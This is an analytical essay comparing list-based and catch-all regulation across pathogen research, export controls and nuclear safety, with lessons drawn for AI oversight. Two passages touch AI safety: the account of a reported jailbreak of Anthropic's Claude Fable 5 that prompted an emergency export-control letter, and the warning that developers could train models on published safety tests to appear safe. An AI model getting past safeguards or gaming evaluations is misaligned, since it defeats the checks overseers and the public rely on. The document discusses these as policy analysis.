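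Other scientists think the wording is too loose. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news feature, reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If those projects posed little danger, the broader rule is over-inclusive in the way Diver described. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) also reports concern that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

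The policy also attaches penalties to a prediction, which the 2010 committee had warned against for the select agent rules. However, the committee was considering automatic decisions based on a sequence, and it favoured assessing experiments case by case, as the new review body will. But a researcher who misjudges an experiment may still lose funding. The test is whether experts would have expected the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", and two competent experts could disagree about that.

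The U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on such research, but the United States Government acknowledges that a ban covering everyone would need further legal action. Purely computational work, including using software to design new biological agents, remains permitted unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern, although a White House group is to monitor the overlap between biology and AI. The select agent rules remain in force and apply regardless of who funds the research.

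The policy was not yet fully in operation in early October 2026. One section gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued the guidance and set up the reviews.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life mostly uses one form of each. A *mirror bacterium* would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but in December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that such organisms could pose an unprecedented danger. In theory, they might threaten all life on Earth.

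The select agent process is badly suited to mirror bacteria. Officials usually consider listing a new agent after it has emerged and scientists have named and studied it. A mirror bacterium would have to exist before anybody could gain the experience that the 2010 committee considered the only reliable guide. Waiting for that experience may be tolerable for most pathogens, but if the scientists' warning is right, it would be disastrous for mirror bacteria.

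A footnote in the 2026 policy places the creation of mirror organisms under "enhancing the harmful consequences of the biological agent". The policy is dated about nineteen months after the warning, or the gap is about twenty-three months if the policy takes effect in mid-November, as Infection Control Today reports. This is quick, but the control applies only to federally funded work. According to 虎嗅网, no government has banned mirror-life research by law, and scientists disagree about whether a ban is appropriate.

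The footnote also shows that a broad rule can still need specific entries, even in a policy meant to replace lists. The category it belongs to describes making an existing agent more dangerous, so the general wording might have missed mirror organisms. A lawyer could argue that building an entirely new organism is something else. Naming mirror organisms in the footnote removed that doubt.

### Lessons drawn for AI

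Anderson-Samways and Acharya studied the programme for lessons in AI regulation. They think it offers a precedent for licensing the development of the riskiest AI models, because laboratories must register before they begin research. Most licensing regimes apply only when a company sells or uses a finished product. A pathogen can escape during research, and Anderson-Samways and Acharya note that someone could likewise steal a dangerous model before its release.

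One criticism of the select agent programme is that its "checklists" handle extreme and uncertain risks poorly. The term covers both the list of pathogens and the procedures that laboratories must follow, which have different faults. A laboratory with a listed virus may follow every procedure and still be unsafe, which is an argument for letting inspectors use more judgement. The programme does not cover an engineered virus that isn't on the list, and better inspections would not change that.

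Anderson-Samways and Acharya prefer Canada's system, which combines a list with a broader duty. Canadian laboratories need a licence for controlled activities with human pathogens, and those doing research must plan for the risks of misuse, including from engineered organisms. Stricter rules apply to a shorter list of especially sensitive agents, which account for only 0.2% of regulated work. They want AI rules to combine fixed requirements for known dangers with case-by-case assessment of others. But Canada's system did not prevent the horsepox synthesis, and even they doubt that it is comprehensive.

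They also draw on the 2010 committee. They argue that if nobody can reliably predict what a new AI model will be able to do, regulators may need a way to pause development until prediction improves. In the meantime, evaluators could keep their own yellow flags by recording behaviours or training methods that preceded a dangerous ability in earlier models. The comparison with pathogens is imperfect because a developer can test a finished model directly, whereas the committee was asked to infer an organism's behaviour from its sequence alone. It fits better for models that developers have only planned and for abilities that nobody has thought to test.

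The committee feared that prediction would assist design, and publishing tests for dangerous AI behaviour carries a similar risk. A developer could train a model on a published test, either to make the model look safe or to make it more dangerous. The paper therefore recommends keeping the most sensitive tests private.

The evidence for these lessons is modest. It comes from published studies and interviews with three former CDC officials, and the authors say that some of their proposals rest on other grounds. One interviewee offered a plausible explanation of why earlier proposals to make the programme less dependent on checklists achieved little. After an accident, CDC officials can say that the laboratory should have followed the checklist, but if they had assessed the risk themselves, they could be held liable for misjudging it. The authors suspect that officials who assess AI risks may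 face the same problem.

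## Export control lists and their catch-all clauses

Governments use export controls to keep hostile states from getting weapons or the goods and knowledge that help make them. Many of these goods are *dual-use*, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, as lasers and computer chips do. A company that wants to sell a product abroad usually needs a licence if the product is on a control list. It may also need one for an unlisted product under a *catch-all clause*, which applies when a stated condition holds, such as a suspicion that the buyer will use the product for weapons. The select agent rules have no such clause, so export law provides better evidence of how well one works.

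### How a list entry works

The European Union's export control list is Annex I to Regulation 2021/821. Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, with coded entries such as 6A001 for certain acoustic systems. The first digit gives the category (6 is sensors and lasers), and the letter gives the kind of item. A is equipment, D is software, and E is technology, which in export law means the know-how for developing, making or using something.

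Most entries set measurable limits. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* describes the 2026 revision, which takes effect on 20 November. The revision raises the limit for rechargeable battery cells from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram, so a cell that stores 400 needs a licence under the old list but not under the new one. It tightens the limit for machines that build DNA. The old entry covered those that make continuous chains of more than 1,500 bases, while the new one starts at 500 and so includes a machine that makes chains of 1,000.

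Some entries combine several measurements. For one class of industrial laser, the general power limit doubles to 2 kilowatts, but a laser in that class whose light spans a very narrow band of frequencies still needs a licence above 500 watts. Measuring the frequency range as well as the power lets the drafters release ordinary factory lasers while still controlling a smaller group.

An exporter can settle all of this from a data sheet. Nobody has to know who the customer is or what the customer intends.

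### Forty-two governments and a veto

Most of the EU's entries come from international groups of supplier states. The main one for dual-use goods is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members agree a common list and then write it into their own laws. Government experts discuss changes during the year, and a plenary meeting adopts them each December. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* reports revised entries for lasers, cameras and parachutes, among others. The members also removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had any military significance. This pruning is more regular than what the 2010 committee found for the select agent list.

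The members decide by consensus, so any one of them, including Russia, can block a change. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, a Russian veto stopped several additions, and a growing number of states adopted the blocked controls on their own. The EU was slow to do so. In January 2024 the European Commission referred to reports of the blockage, but the member states did not confirm replacement commitments until May 2025. That September, the Commission issued the new entries, which covered quantum computers and advanced chips (WorldECR, *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements*, 2025).

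That took twenty months, even though experts had already discussed the items and described them in technical detail. The hazard was known but stayed off the list for political reasons, so better foresight would not have helped.

### Who has to suspect what

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations. The catch-alls are in Part 744 and depend on the end use or the end user. Section 744.22, which BIS introduced in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021), covers military intelligence uses in China, Russia and several other countries. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" of such a use, and the regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability. BIS may also inform a company that it needs a licence because there is "an unacceptable risk" of such a use. The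 same formula appears in other end-use rules, including BIS's (2022) controls on certain cameras.

Lawyers call the resulting notice an *"is informed" letter*. BIS can send one privately to a single company, and it takes effect immediately, without the public comment a new regulation normally needs. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, often as a first step towards a public rule.

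Two other American powers deal with new technology. BIS can temporarily classify an item under the code 0Y521 if it offers a significant military or intelligence advantage or raises foreign policy concerns. In January 2020 it did this for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images. The classification lapses after a year unless officials renew it or agree a permanent entry. Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is broader. It requires several departments to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, with a chance for the public to comment, and lets Commerce impose interim controls on them.

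The EU spreads similar powers over four articles of its regulation.

| Provision | What it covers | Who must know or suspect something |
|---|---|---|
| US section 744.22, first trigger | Items for military intelligence in named countries | The exporter must know of the use, or of a high probability of it |
| US section 744.22, "is informed" letter | The transactions that BIS specifies | BIS must find an unacceptable risk; the exporter need only have been told |
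| US temporary classification | A new item that BIS describes | Officials must have noticed the item |
| US section 1758 | Emerging and foundational technologies | Officials must have identified the technology |
| EU Article 4 | Unlisted items for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in embargoed countries, or as parts for illegally exported arms | The authority informs the exporter, or an exporter that is aware of the use tells the authority |
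| EU Article 5 | Unlisted surveillance technology for repression or serious human rights abuses | As in Article 4, but the exporter's awareness comes from its own checks on the buyer |
| EU Article 9 | Items that one member state adds for public security or human rights | That state's government must have noticed the item |
| EU Article 10 | Items on another member state's national list | The exporter's own authority must suspect a dangerous use and say so |

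Articles 4 and 5 also let member states cover exporters that only have grounds for suspicion. In 2023, the Netherlands used Article 9 to control advanced chipmaking machines that were not yet on the common list.

Suppose a firm receives an order for an unlisted sensor from a trading company in China. If the firm learns that the real customer is a military intelligence unit, it needs a licence even if no official has contacted it. If American intelligence knows this but the firm doesn't, BIS can send the firm a letter telling it that it needs a licence. If the customer hides its purpose from everybody, the firm can lawfully ship the sensor without a licence. A control list could require a licence even in that last case, but only if the sensor were already on it.

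### The A100, the A800 and the H20

American controls on AI chips began with a letter. In August 2022 Nvidia told investors that the government had informed it that it needed a licence to sell its A100 chip, and the forthcoming H100, to China. The public rule followed on 7 October. It applied to a chip that met both of two limits:

- *processing performance* of at least 4,800, which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation;
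- an *interconnect*, the link through which chips exchange data, of at least 600 gigabytes per second.

The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 312 by the bit length gives 4,992. Its interconnect runs at 600 gigabytes per second, so the chip reached both limits. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but needed no licence because its interconnect ran at 400 gigabytes per second. The drafters had used interconnect speed as a sign that a chip was meant for large AI clusters, but customers could still build clusters with the slower link.

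BIS revised the rule in October 2023, about eleven months after the A800 appeared. It dropped the interconnect limit and added *performance density*, which divides processing performance by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density measure was meant to stop companies from combining several small chips to do the work of a large one. The strictest tier now covered chips with a performance of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if the density was at least 5.92. A second tier covered chips with a performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

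| Chip | Performance | Interconnect (GB/s) | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not covered | Not covered |

After the revision, Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market. It fell just below 2,400 on performance and below 3.2 on density, so it escaped both tiers. But it had fast memory, which matters a great deal for running a trained model and which neither version of the rule measured. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government had informed it by letter that the H20 also needed a licence, because of the risk that Chinese buyers would use it in a supercomputer. The letter closed the gap in a day, whereas the previous revision had taken most of a year to close a similar one.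 Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and commitments.

Nvidia said in July 2025 that the government had promised to grant the licences after all. In January 2026 BIS went further and agreed to consider Chinese applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 on the government's performance measure and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a score of about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20. Officials' judgement of the risk had changed more than the chips had, and precise thresholds make such a shift visible but do not prevent it.

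The EU adopted the American density threshold three years after the United States did. Its 2025 entry started at a performance of 6,000, which excluded the A100. The 2026 revision adds data-centre chips with a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. It therefore covers both the A100 and the A800, the redesigned version that Nvidia made to replace the A100 about four years earlier.

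### Intrusion software

Wassenaar's controls on hacking tools had the opposite fault from the first chip rule. According to *Wassenaar Arrangement* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the members added internet surveillance systems and "intrusion software" to the list in December 2013. They wanted to restrict companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. No measure like wattage or bandwidth separates spyware from other programs, so the drafters defined intrusion software as software that evades detection or defeats a device's protections, and then extracts data or changes how a program runs. The entry controlled the tools for producing and delivering such software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

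Security researchers do much the same work as attackers. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher may write a short program that exploits it and send the program, with an explanation, to the software's maker. If the maker is abroad, the explanation could count as controlled technology and need a licence. When BIS proposed adopting the entry in May 2015, researchers and software companies protested. BIS did not adopt it, and American negotiators returned to Wassenaar to ask for different wording.

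In December 2017 the members exempted technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks. The United States issued a rule adopting the revised controls in October 2021, nearly eight years after the original agreement. The mistake was slow to correct because changes required consensus, so Russia or any other member could have blocked the correction as easily as a new entry.

### A control on model weights

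In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule on the worldwide spread of AI technology. The rule limited chip exports and created an export control list entry for model *weights*, the billions of learned numbers that make up an AI model. The entry applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, unless the developer had published the weights. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security.

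The entry therefore never had a real test, but one weakness was apparent. It did not cover the way most people use an advanced model, which is to send requests over the internet to its developer's computers, without the weights ever moving. According to another analysis from Just Security, a foreign adversary might get controlled information, such as code for missile guidance, by asking a public model for it.

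### Claude Fable 5

Thirteen months later the same administration used a catch-all against that route. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

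Then Amazon's researchers found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, and that officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

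The instrument was an "is informed" letter. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, quotes its central demand that Anthropic obtain an individual licence before giving either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. That term covered foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence, and some of Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

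Lutnick cited section 744.22 and the interim-control power in section 1758, but he did not explain what Anthropic's models had to do with military intelligence. The fullest public account of the government's reasons came from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model.

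Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had found only minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's later tests found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier for others to check. The argument resembles the one over intrusion software, because the request that worried officials was also one that defenders make every day.

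The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that section 744.22 concerns particular countries, whereas Lutnick's order applied to all foreigners. It also questions whether a user who receives an answer from a model has received an export. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations, and a Fable user never sees the weights or the source code. The government could reply that a rival can train a copy on a model's answers, but BIS has said that potential access to technology does not alone count as a release. Congress had apparently seen the gap too, since the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. A customer sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

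The dispute ended by negotiation. On 26 June Lutnick allowed named organisations to use Mythos 5 again but kept the right to change the list of organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more coding requests that are harmless. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models. No law required anybody to approve Fable 5 before release, but Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

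Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, says the government imposed the controls outside existing frameworks for assessing AI risk and never gave a clear threshold that set Fable apart from comparable models. It is right about the AI frameworks, though the controls did come from established export law. That law let officials stop the model without giving them an agreed test for deciding whether they should.

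### Speed, suspicion and notice

The letter arrived three days after the release and about a day after the companies' calls, far faster than any list amendment described so far. It came before the public had seen any evidence of the jailbreak, so the time to control was effectively zero. If the jailbreak had been as grave as Sacks claimed, waiting for a new list entry would have been reckless.

Catch-alls can deal with a known hazard that the drafters left out, as with the H20, or with an unlisted route to a listed danger, but they do nothing about a hazard that neither officials nor exporters suspect. The government had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release, by Anthropic's account, but it acted only after Amazon reported a problem. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to it, had the skill to find the flaw and the standing to reach senior officials.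 A danger found in a less well-connected laboratory might not lead to a letter within a day, or at all.

The other weakness is that developers get too little notice of what is controlled. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick asking what evidence he had, whether he had followed the consultation process in section 1758, whether other public models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A developer could answer the last two questions by reading a list entry. Lutnick's letter did not bind other developers, and those that heard about it could not tell whether their own models were next. OpenAI did not receive the same order, but *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company was asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

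Some secrecy can be justified. If BIS announced a chip control months in advance, Chinese buyers could stock up, and publishing a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it would help attackers. Neither reason requires officials to keep their criteria secret after the emergency. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government is left with emergency export controls and private pressure because it has no standard process for evaluating models and no remedies proportionate to the problem.

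The chip letter of August 2022 led within six weeks to a public rule, which critics could show was badly drafted. The Fable letter led to a better filter and promises from one company, but no list entry. Officials who face the next jailbreak will therefore have to decide again what level of danger is unacceptable.

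## The nuclear design basis and accidents beyond it

A nuclear plant's *design basis* is the set of accidents and natural events that the law requires it to withstand. Nvidia could offer a redesigned chip within weeks of a new export rule, but a nuclear plant is much harder to change once built, so its design basis shapes it for decades. The design basis is an enumerated list, but a demanding one, because the plant has to pass a calculation for each entry.

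### How designers choose the list

American regulators developed the approach in the 1960s and used it to license most of the plants still running today. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, the present regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), asked six senior officials to review its rules. *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* (Miller, Cubbage and colleagues, 2011) describes a design basis with three parts: disturbances expected during a plant's life, postulated accidents such as a broken pipe, and external events such as earthquakes and floods.

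For natural events, the NRC's general design criteria require designers to start from the most severe event on record in the area and add a margin, because the records are short and inexact. The margin helps with a flood somewhat higher than the highest on record, but less with one that is much higher. If an eight-metre flood occurs on average once in a thousand years, there is about a 90% chance that a hundred years of records will not include one.

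Designers must also assume that one safety component fails when it is needed during an accident. This *single-failure criterion* requires them to install two sets of pumps, with separate power supplies, where one set would otherwise be enough. They do not have to assume that two components fail independently.

These requirements are based on *defence in depth*, the practice of providing several layers of protection in case one fails. Conservative design and good workmanship make faults rare, and spare equipment deals with the faults that still occur. If the fuel overheats anyway, a strong building called the containment holds in the radioactive material, and emergency plans protect people nearby if the containment leaks. The containment and the emergency plans can work even when nobody predicted what damaged the fuel.

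### The largest pipe break

The best-known design-basis accident is a *loss-of-coolant accident*, in which a pipe breaks and the water that cools the reactor escapes. The governing rule, 10 CFR 50.46 (eCFR, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*), covers breaks of every size up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe in the cooling system, with water escaping from both ends.

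In an invented plant, a pipe 30 inches across inside breaks, leaving two open ends with a total area of nearly ten square feet. The chain reaction stops, but the fuel still gives off several per cent of its full-power heat, something like 200 megawatts in a large reactor. The designers assume that the electricity grid has failed too. They then apply the single-failure criterion, for example by supposing that one of two emergency diesel generators doesn't start, which leaves half the emergency pumps without power.

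With what remains, the calculated result has to stay within five limits, most of which concern the *cladding*, the thin metal tubes that hold the fuel:

- the cladding gets no hotter than 2,200°F (about 1,204°C);
- oxidation consumes no more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point;
- the reaction of cladding with water or steam produces no more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted;
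- the core keeps a shape that water can still cool;
- the emergency system keeps the core at an acceptably low temperature for as long as the remaining radioactivity requires.

The temperature limit matters because the reaction between hot zirconium and steam releases more heat, makes the cladding brittle and produces hydrogen, which can explode. If the company's computer model gives a peak of 2,050°F, the plant is 150 degrees below the 2,200°F limit and passes. If the company later finds an error that changes the calculated peak by more than 50 degrees, it has to tell the NRC within 30 days, even if the plant still passes.

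Engineers had a reasonable argument for concentrating on the largest break. Nothing else drains a reactor as fast, so pumps that can keep up with it should also keep up with a smaller leak. By the same reasoning, a plant that survives the worst accident on the list should survive lesser ones, including those not on the list.

The weak point is treating the largest break as the worst. Water escapes fastest through the largest break, but a smaller one can be more dangerous in other ways. A large break lowers the pressure in the reactor almost at once, which lets high-volume pumps push water in. A small break can leave the pressure too high for those pumps, so the plant depends on different ones. It also unfolds over hours instead of minutes, which gives the operators more time both to help and to make mistakes. Small breaks also happen much more often. The cooling rule does require companies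 to calculate breaks of different sizes, but the calculation assumes that the safety systems work apart from a single assumed failure, and that nobody switches them off.

### Small breaks and Three Mile Island

The Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in October 1975, was the first full attempt to consider accidents beyond the list. A team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined two plants and estimated how often each kind of accident would start and what it would lead to. Miller and colleagues point out that the team ignored whether an event belonged to the design basis.

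The results did not match the regulator's priorities. At one plant, small breaks contributed more to the risk of a melted core than the large break that dominated licensing. At the other, most of the risk came from *transients*, which are disturbances, such as a stopped pump, that upset the balance between the heat a reactor makes and the heat it loses. A transient is usually harmless, but it becomes dangerous if the reactor fails to shut down or if cooling fails after shutdown.

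The study estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Critics doubted the precision of such figures, and a 1978 review for the NRC concluded that the team had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down within seconds. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open. The light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Water escaped through the valve for more than two hours, which turned an ordinary transient into a small loss-of-coolant accident.

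The emergency pumps started automatically and could have kept the core covered. The operators saw a high water level in one part of the system, concluded that the reactor had too much water, and cut the flow. About half the core melted. The containment held, and little radioactivity reached the public.

So designing the plant for a large leak had not made it safe against a small one. The pumps were big enough for a far larger leak, but nobody had prepared the operators to recognise a slow one. In September 1977 a valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there had also cut back the emergency water, but they recognised the leak in time. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had urged it to send operators new instructions, but these had not reached Three Mile Island.

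After the Three Mile Island accident, according to Miller and colleagues, the NRC imposed about 120 actions on each plant. It had no settled method for choosing among them, and it later removed some that turned out to do little for safety. The Rogovin report, from one of the official inquiries, recommended widening the range of design-basis accidents and relying much more on quantitative risk analysis.

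### Counting the sequences

The method Rasmussen's team used is now called *probabilistic risk assessment*. For each event that might disturb the plant, analysts go through the safety systems in turn and ask what happens if each one works and what happens if it fails. Each path through these outcomes is a sequence, and its frequency is the frequency of the first event multiplied by the probability of each later step.

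If a plant has five safety systems and each either works or fails, a given disturbance has 32 possible sequences. In one of them everything works, and in five a single system fails. The other 26 involve two or more failures. An analysis built on the single-failure criterion leaves these out, while a risk assessment includes all 32 and ranks them. It can show that a combination of ordinary failures, such as a stopped pump followed by a stuck valve, deserves more attention than a large pipe break.

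An analyst still has to draw the branches and supply the numbers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a plant loses the electricity grid once in twenty years, and that each of its two diesel generators fails to start one time in fifty. If the failures are independent, both generators fail one time in 2,500, and the plant loses all its power once in 50,000 years. But suppose that once in a thousand years a flood cuts off the grid and disables both generators. Floods alone would then cause total power loss fifty times as often as the first calculation suggested, and an analyst who had left them out would not find the omission by checking the arithmetic.

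Mistaken intervention is hard to model for a similar reason. An analyst can estimate how often an operator forgets to start a pump, but would find it much harder to list all the ways a well-meaning operator might stop one that is working. Risk assessment, then, is good at finding unlisted combinations of known failures but can't find a cause or dependence that nobody has put into the model.

The NRC adopted the method cautiously. After Three Mile Island it encouraged companies to search their plants for weak points, but did not order them to. By 2011 every operating plant had a risk assessment, though few rules required one and the quality varied. Newer designs had to include one.

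### Additions to the list

From the 1980s, the NRC dealt with dangers beyond the design basis by writing a separate requirement for each, without changing the list of design-basis events.

| Event beyond the design basis | Early public evidence | First binding control | Time to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor fails to shut down after a transient | Regulator's questions to companies in the early 1970s | Rule of 1984 | More than ten years |
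| Station blackout | Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | Rule of 1988 | About thirteen years |
| Large fires and explosions | Attacks of September 2001 | Orders of February 2002 | About five months |
| Long loss of power after a natural disaster | Fukushima, March 2011 | Order of March 2012 | One year |

The 1984 rule required backup equipment, separate from the ordinary shutdown system, that would limit the damage if the control rods failed to go in. Station blackout is the loss of all alternating-current power, from both the grid and the plant's own generators. The 1988 rule required each plant to show that it could cope with a blackout for a set period, four or eight hours for most plants, on the assumption that power would be back by then. The NRC also exempted the blackout equipment from the strict quality requirements that apply to safety equipment within the design basis.

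The difference in speed has a legal explanation. The NRC may order whatever is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public without weighing the cost. Any further requirement must improve safety substantially and justify its cost. Officials had come to treat the design basis as the definition of adequate protection, so most proposals to go beyond it had to pass the cost test. After the attacks of 2001, the NRC decided that adequate protection now required more, and it ordered plants to prepare for losing large areas to fire or explosion. It made those requirements a permanent rule in 2009.

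The last two times are too short, since engineers had known for decades before either disaster that a reactor without power would overheat. Controls adopted quickly may also work poorly. Common Dreams (2011) carried a release from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, about internal NRC documents in which technical staff doubted that key measures adopted after 2001 would work.

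### Six metres and fourteen

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant off from the grid. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, and the emergency diesel generators started. As far as Miller and colleagues could tell, the plant had responded as designed until then. About forty minutes later, the first large tsunami wave flooded the site and knocked out all alternating-current power at five of the six reactors.

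The wave was more than 14 metres high. The plant was originally designed for 3.1 metres, and its operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had since raised the figure to 5.7 metres and then to 6.1. Spare generators were little help because the water reached them together. One air-cooled generator at the sixth reactor survived, and staff used it to bring the fifth and sixth reactors to a safe state. The first reactor lost cooling within hours, the third after about 36 hours and the second after about 71. The fuel in all three was damaged, and hydrogen from the hot cladding exploded.

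The list included a tsunami, but not one of that height. In 2002 a Japanese government body warned that a great tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the offshore trench. In 2008 the company used this warning to calculate a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the site. Its managers thought the assumption too speculative to act on and referred the question to an engineering society for further study. The company gave the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake.

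Fukushima therefore belongs among the hazards that somebody knew about but left out of the rule, though how well anybody knew about it is debatable. Japanese courts acquitted former executives of criminal negligence, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in 2025, partly because the judges doubted that the tsunami forecast was reliable enough to oblige the company to shut the plant. But the company could have moved generators or sealed rooms against water without shutting it, and neither step required much confidence in the tsunami's exact height.

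The NRC's *A comparison of U.S. and Japanese regulatory requirements* (2013) found that Japan's design-basis requirements were much like the American ones, but that Japan apparently had no requirements for station blackout or a reactor's failure to shut down, and no regulatory guidance on tsunamis. Under a Japanese design guide, reviewers did not need to consider a long loss of power, because the operator could expect to repair the lines or generators. Before the Fukushima accident, regulators and industry had said publicly that a severe accident was practically impossible. The NRC's staff cautioned against assuming that American rules would have prevented the accident.

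### The patchwork

The American task force concluded that a sequence like Fukushima's was unlikely in the United States and that its reactors could keep running. But it criticised the rules as a "patchwork", built up piece by piece as events exposed new problems. Some dangers were in the design basis, some had their own rules, and others depended on voluntary programmes. Inspectors paid less attention to the requirements beyond the design basis, and little to the voluntary programmes because there were no requirements to inspect them against.

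Miller and colleagues' first recommendation was therefore that the NRC build a "logical, systematic, and coherent" framework. The existing design basis would stay largely as it was. A new category, the *extended design basis*, would bring together the rules on blackout, failure to shut down and similar events, and would have its own quality standards. The NRC would use risk assessment to help decide which events belonged in the category, and defence in depth to guide what it required for them. Voluntary programmes could help companies comply but could no longer replace rules.

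In May 2014 the commissioners rejected their staff's main proposals for carrying out the idea, including the new category, and referred it to a longer review of how the agency manages risk. They closed that review in 2016 and kept the existing framework. The prevailing view was that current rules already gave adequate protection, that the orders issued since Fukushima had dealt with the specific weaknesses, and that reorganising the whole framework would take years of work for a safety gain that would be hard to measure.

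Some of this argument came from the task force itself. It had found no imminent danger, and it admitted that the new framework alone would neither add nor remove any requirements. Experience after Three Mile Island also gave grounds for caution about large reform programmes.

On the other hand, the specific orders repeated the pattern the task force had complained about, because each responded to the last accident. A category with its own standards and inspectors would have given regulators a place to put the next danger before it caused an accident. It might also have ended the habit of treating everything outside the original list as optional, though the record doesn't settle this. The new category could not have identified the events that belonged in it, so officials would still have needed to notice a 15.7-metre tsunami estimate and believe it.

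### Portable pumps and generators

The most useful change after Fukushima was to prepare plants for a loss of power from any cause, predicted or not. In March 2012 the NRC ordered every plant to prepare to cope indefinitely without its permanent electrical supplies. The industry responded with *FLEX* (diverse and flexible coping strategies). The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes its four elements: portable equipment that can supply water and power, safe storage for that equipment on and off the site, procedures for using it, and a programme of training and maintenance.

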